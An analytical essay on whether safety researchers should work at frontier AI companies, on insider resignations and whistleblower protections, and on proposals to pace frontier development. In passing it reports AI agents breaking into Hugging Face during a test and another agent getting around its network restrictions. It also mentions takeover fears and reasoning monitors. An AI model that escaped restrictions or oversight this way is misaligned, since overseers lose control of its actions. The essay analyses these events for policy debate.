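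A doctor who treats the inmates of a brutal prison could defend herself in the same way. Her work helps the prison run smoothly, but she does it for the inmates, and they would probably want her to stay. A guard who said he was gentler than another guard would be has a weaker defence, because guarding is what makes the prison brutal. A researcher who looks for deception in models is more like the doctor, and one who trains the next, larger model is more like the guard. Many jobs are somewhere in between, and a company can move people from one kind of work to the other. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try something else.

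People can also feel complicit in present harms. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several Google employees said they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology. Their objection didn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction, and their situation was closer to George's than most safety researchers' situations are.

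Pay and loyalty may also distort a researcher's judgement once she has joined. Much of her pay will probably be company shares that she receives only after staying for a certain time. If she later concludes that the company should delay a model, the delay could cost her a great deal of money. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and admits that this creates a conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee replied to his essay that the value of such shares hardly affected what he argued for inside the company. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

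A third participant in that discussion recalled the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing may bias people more than money does. That bias would be harder to remove, because a researcher can give away her shares more easily than she can change her social circle. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and saving enough money to be able to leave. The charity, which gives careers advice, has connections of its own. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

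Finally, a respected researcher lends a company credibility when she joins it. Outsiders may conclude that the company must be safe if someone so worried is willing to work there. Carlsmith published his essay partly to prevent this, and listed ways his views differed from what he took to be the typical view at Anthropic. But far more people will hear that a company has hired a well-known critic than read a long essay about his reservations. One reader observed that many employees seemed to share Carlsmith's opinions, but that those opinions didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying.

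### Whether insiders have changed anything

Gebru's removal from Google in 2020 is the best-known case of a company overruling its own critic. Her paper criticised large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. She set conditions for complying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them, and the company treated this as an immediate resignation. Three months later it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of the ethics team, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct. The paper still appeared at a conference in March 2021, and the dispute brought it many more readers.

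Jan Leike had more formal authority at OpenAI, where he and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led a team working on how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly never got that share. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Within weeks Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

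Less famous employees describe similar frustrations. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found the company increasingly divided into separate groups and harder to influence. Mrinank Sharma, who built and led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* also reports that he had helped put defences against bioterrorism into the company's products.

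These cases show that even senior staff can lose when safety or ethics conflicts with an important product. They are a poor guide to how often insiders succeed, because people who resign explain why in public, while hardly anyone hears when a manager agrees to postpone a risky release. Companies could make the record more complete by publishing how often they have delayed or changed a model at a safety team's request. Until they do, an applicant should expect some influence over safeguards but little over whether the company builds the next model.

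### Leaving and staying in September 2026

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. His description of his job, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, makes clear that this is capabilities research. In his resignation post he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

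In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pressing on. He did not accuse the company of faking its safety research.

Some of his colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the company was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both statements appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger was worried about future systems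 and called the risk from existing models "low".

Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team three weeks earlier to join METR, the organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. In The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he says there is "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years", though he doesn't know the exact probability. At METR he planned to study where misalignment comes from and whether current safeguards are good enough. According to NDTV's *'Immense Harm In 5 Years'*, he thinks METR's work is important but insufficient, and wants more organisations that can evaluate the companies independently.

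Coxon, Hubinger and Engels all think the danger is serious, so their jobs explain their different choices better than their estimates of the risk do. Coxon was making models more capable, and by leaving he stopped contributing to the harm he feared. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone who works on preventing that harm. Engels had found an employer where he could do safety research without helping a company compete. All three choices are defensible on these grounds, though the case for Hubinger's depends on whether his work can succeed without the plan he says is missing.

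Coxon also influenced public debate far more by leaving than he could have expected to by staying. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about a million. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg attributes much of this to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier that year. Support from colleagues who still worked at Anthropic also helped. Other researchers who resign couldn't count on either, and most would probably get no more attention than Sharma did.

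### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many people thought Coxon and his colleagues were advertising the power of Anthropic's products, or inviting regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Financial Express adds that venture capitalists say market leaders who want a slowdown are trying to preserve their lead.

Coxon is a bad example of this. He resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any equity, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising its valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. A marketing department also seems unlikely to ask the company's own engineers to reconsider their jobs.

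Other evidence comes from private conversations that Axios had over several months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whom it found increasingly frightened. The newsletter Big Technology argues that the warnings are terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to halt data centres just as both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. It points out that whistleblowers may benefit personally, through book deals, podcasts and jobs with campaign groups. But Coxon couldn't have known that his post would do so much better than Sharma's.

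The companies' own statements are harder to interpret. The Jerusalem Post carries a report that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it offered its shares for sale. Lawyers list risks in offering documents so that investors can't later complain that they weren't told, so the warning doesn't prove that the executives believe it. But it is also unlikely to be advertising, since few companies would advertise in such a document. A company can both believe a warning and profit from it, and its executives may then emphasise the dangers that only a large company could manage.

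Some critics accept that the staff are sincere and think this makes matters worse. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reads the statements as an admission that Anthropic is building something its own people regard as a weapon of mass destruction. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent. He says the danger comes from agents that have hacking tools, few restrictions and no supervision for days at a time, and that the companies would lose almost nothing by stopping work on them. Stopping would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But companies run such agents partly to find out what a model can do, and criminals could still try to build them from an ordinary model. Newport's moral complaint, which doesn't depend on his argument about agents, is that an employee who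 believes what Hubinger says he believes owes the public an explanation of why she still goes to work.

The evidence therefore counts strongly against the marketing charge for employees, and less strongly for executives. None of it shows that the employees are right about the risk. They see unreleased models, which gives them relevant knowledge, but they also spend their days among people who share their fears. Lichtenberg describes how a belief, true or false, can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it.

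### What protects an employee who speaks out

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with financial loss unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company or mention that they had signed. It stopped after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours warns that companies could still put pressure on former staff in other ways.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence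 that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response.

The act wouldn't have covered much of what Coxon did. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes someone who worked on pretraining. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, and doesn't mention posts on social media. Coxon was also complaining about the pace of an entire industry, and that pace may be legal. The act wouldn't have covered Gebru's concerns either, since bias and the environmental cost of language models are not catastrophic risks under it. Employees concerned about present harms have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken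 some other law.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only if she reported the problem to the authorities first and they did nothing, or if the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that was meant to protect AI workers nationwide, including those who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

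A researcher can also negotiate before she accepts a job, while the company is still trying to hire her. Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his work there. He could publish anything else he liked, including on AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He says he would regard any failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave. A new graduate has less bargaining power than Carlsmith, a well-known philosopher, but she can at least ask to see the agreement she would have to sign when she leaves.

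## Whether researchers should slow frontier work

A frontier company can still train its next model after a researcher leaves. In 2026, many people inside these companies began to ask for the whole industry to slow down. They want pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, alone or by agreement, so that safeguards can keep up. This would give alignment researchers more time, but it would also delay any benefits from the next models and might give the lead to a company or country that hadn't slowed down.

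### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI would improve medicine so much that every year without it costs 6 million lives. A year's delay also gives researchers time to reduce the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more of them in expectation than it costs if it reduces that risk by more than

6,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

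If the risk is 10 per cent, a year's work would only have to reduce it to 9.925 per cent. That threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions, which are varied one at a time in the table.

| Changed assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 points |
| Faster medicine would save only 600,000 lives a year | 0.0075 points |
| Each patient saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.019 points |
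| AI would also prevent other catastrophes, which add 0.034 points of risk a year | 0.109 points |
| AI would prevent every death, about 62 million a year | 0.78 points |
| Future generations count, over a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

The row about other catastrophes reflects an argument in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022). If a well-behaved superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is a large part of it. The 0.034 points come from Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The calculation assumes that such a disaster would kill everyone.

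Most of these thresholds are still low, so the result usually depends on what researchers would achieve in the extra year. Removing a tenth of a 10 per cent risk lowers it by one percentage point, which is enough in every row. Removing a hundredth of a 1 per cent risk lowers it by 0.01 points, which is enough only if medicine would save few lives or if future generations count.

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled nearby galaxies, and found that every second of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives. Extinction would lose all of them, whereas even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction, because the galaxies will last for billions of years.

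### Bostrom's case for hurrying

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive and is far more impatient. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it immediately lengthens the average life when

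(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI would end ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The formula values a life by adding up its years, but Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. It also compares launching now with never launching, when the real choice is about timing.

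When he lets people choose a date, the best delay is usually under ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is high. The delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. People who dislike risking the years they already have should wait longer.

However, his treatment of mortality overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives only 62 million. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a delay of a year or two would do about a third of the harm his model implies.

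Bostrom's preferred plan is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers will be able to study the system itself, and he wants its release to depend on the results of repeated tests. This is a sensible reason to save some of the delay for the end. But the plan requires a company to contain a dangerous system while testing it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company would also have to hold back its most valuable product just when it could first sell it.

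He adds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a government that gave priority to the worst off should want AI sooner. This counts against opposing AI companies on behalf of the poor, provided that the poor would actually get the new medicine.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this kind of argument "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the forum discussion of *optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply to critics concedes that counting only living people may not be the right view overall, but defends it as one voice in a "moral parliament". That is a fair reason to explore the view, but it limits the conclusions we can draw from it. Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight should accept a much longer delay than Bostrom recommends,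 as his own 2003 paper implies.

### Why each company waits for the others

Even people convinced that delay is worthwhile may refuse to slow down alone. Suppose laboratories A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for each laboratory, with A's first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

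If B slows, A does best to slow as well (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), because a larger share of the market isn't worth the extra danger. If B races, A does best to race (2 rather than 0), because it would face the danger anyway and lose its customers too. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. A should therefore slow only if *q* is more than two thirds. Two companies that both want to slow down will race if each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will slow.

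Verification can solve this problem. If A can see what B is training, A can slow down first and speed up again if B doesn't follow, so A risks losing a few weeks rather than the whole market.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem. If the two 3s in the table become 5s, racing alone is the best outcome. Each laboratory then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Being certain that B has slowed makes A more tempted to race, so the companies would need a penalty as well as inspectors. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and fine it 2, racing while the other slows is worth 5 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 4 when *d* is above one half.

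Which table applies depends partly on how dangerous executives believe a race would be. An executive who thinks it could kill his own family may rate racing alone a 3, while one who thinks the danger is science fiction will rate it a 5. Evidence about the risk could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection would.

Better safety methods can make things worse if the people who decide when to launch accept too much risk. According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a forum post, humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish people who value their own survival would accept more. Suppose a company's owner will launch at any risk below 20 per cent, while humanity should accept no more than 3. He waits while the risk is 40 per cent. If researchers then reduce it to 15 per cent, he launches and exposes everyone to a danger they didn't face while he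 waited. This gives safety researchers a reason to care who makes the decision, but not a reason to stop their work, since he might have launched anyway under pressure from a rival.

### Checking that a rival has slowed

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. The evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, and would report incidents. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to have METR assess its models and practices, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which a rival would want to know before deciding whether to slow down.

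In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that AI companies have given evaluators less access than promised. He thinks letting evaluators in does some good, but that the companies are holding back partly to protect trade secrets. This will be hard to avoid, because evaluators need to see the same methods that competitors would most like to copy.

The companies also need to agree on what to measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could monitor AI better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives its logarithm, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.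 Pachocki expects important new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be and hasn't proposed that range as the limit.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with a total "surprise" of 130 on the logarithmic scale. The model that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 1.0, while the one that splits it into 200 scores 0.65 and appears to have passed the danger zone, although neither model is better. Measuring surprise per character would remove this problem, but Exame mentions another that would remain. Training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing the measurement. Pachocki recommends combining perplexity with other measures for such reasons.

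Altman supported the proposal, but Pachocki did not specify what researchers would have to achieve before developers could pass the limit, or who would check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). One milestone he mentioned is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Without an agreed test, each company could declare that its own replacement worked.

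### From a pause to a pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio and Musk signed it. None of the leading companies stopped, LeCun and Ng campaigned against the idea, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

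The signatories' first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days that the signatories were worrying about imaginary minds. They pointed instead to exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also rejected the idea that a race to build ever larger models was inevitable, so their reply wasn't a defence of fast development.

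Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun didn't sign. Companies could accept this statement more easily than the pause letter because it didn't require signatories to slow their work.

Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He argues that models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them for danger was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. This is partly right, but it also suits Amodei, who spent the next three years building larger models. Researchers could have used six months to work on security, regulation or inspection methods, all of which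 the companies need today.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) puts the number at 1,324 and lists Pachocki and Sutskever among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the world would need to slow down at some point and that the company hoped to help build the tools (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

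The employees asked for a way to slow AI development but did not yet ask anyone to use it, which probably explains why executives could sign too. A more demanding letter could have applied the logic of the payoff table by having each signatory promise to stop work on self-improving AI if half the staff of every leading company made the same promise. Nobody would have had to stop alone, and the number of signatures would have shown how many people were serious about stopping.

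In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said the industry had to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As the next step after embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and then for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

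Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said his company had already delayed a model over safety concerns. Huang has continued to campaign against slowing down. LeCun told the French outlet Alliancy that month that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, slowing their development would do little to prevent a takeover by superintelligence, though it might still prevent break-ins.

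According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September, Trump and several company heads did sign a White House accord that recommends outside checks on AI companies, but it is voluntary.

### What the companies have given up

OpenAI has stopped work several times, usually after something went wrong. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models OpenAI meant to release. In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models when the models could use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when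 it was confident in its new safeguards. OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that had done worse in safety tests.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition makes commercial sense, because a company far ahead can pause without losing its lead. But people worry most about a close race, and if two companies in one both adopt this condition, neither will pause, because neither has a significant lead.

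By November Anthropic was doing more than this policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that it would continue if safety and security weren't good enough by January. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It did this in the same month it first sold shares to the public, when investors had good reason to want new products.

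Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, though he considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes that Congress stop companies from using a new frontier model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, which exempts safety research.

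Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this offer so lame that he can hardly find words for it. He had earlier compared the companies to people driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who need to stop the car rather than brake a little. If AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the voluntary wait would add at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, the voluntary wait is much too short, and its main value is to show that a company can obey such a rule and stay in business.

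Competitors show little sign of having followed. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hassabis supported pacing in September, but a company that expects its rivals to slow down has more to gain by continuing, at least if the harder version of the payoff table applies.

### Rivals in China

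Opponents of a slowdown often say that China would overtake the United States, an argument Amodei takes seriously. He estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay all of it.

This assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed. If they depend partly on American methods and models, they would also slow down once there was less to copy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to increase that effect by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing the theft of models, and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The blogger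 thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would advance the frontier very far by itself. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if China joined it, because if he wouldn't, China isn't his real objection.

The same measures give China a reason to refuse. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. A government that believes this won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is useful because neither country has to reveal what it is training, but neither can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.

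### Who would control the brakes

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He complains that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and then keep everyone else out.

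The worry about officials is reasonable, and it applies to any agency that can stop a company from trading. A legislature can reduce the danger by limiting the agency to published tests and letting companies appeal to a court. Whether the worry about competitors is justified depends on how the rule works. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier restrains the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up, whereas an expensive licence would protect the leaders. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence when people sue them for damage, which suggests that he isn't only trying to protect his own business.

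Openly published models are a harder case because nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic did not sign an open letter in July defending such models, though it says it has never advocated banning them. But an agreement to slow down would eventually have to cover these models, and covering them would concentrate power further.

### What pacing does for people harmed now

The complaint that Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023 still applies to much of the plan. If Anthropic delays training its next model from November to January, that doesn't help a woman whom a hiring tool rejects in December. The tool may run on a model that is several years old, and the employer can keep using it.

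For the same reason, though, a slowdown at the frontier may do less harm than its opponents fear. Hospitals and laboratories can also keep using existing models, and Bostrom himself notes that new medicines must go through long clinical trials. If most of the medical benefit over the next few years comes from using today's systems better, delaying the next one by a year would cause far fewer deaths than the 6 million in the invented example.

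Parts of the plan could help with present harms if designed to do so. Evaluators with access to a company's records could check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, as well as whether agents are evading their restrictions. Holding back a release until a company is better at detecting misuse should also prevent some fraud. Amodei writes that slower progress would give society more time to deliberate, but a legislature that spent the time only on recursive self-improvement would leave the hiring tool unchanged. Ethics researchers who are asked to support a slowdown can reasonably ask for something in return, such as a requirement that every audit report error rates for each group. They are most likely to get it while companies and legislators are still writing the rules.
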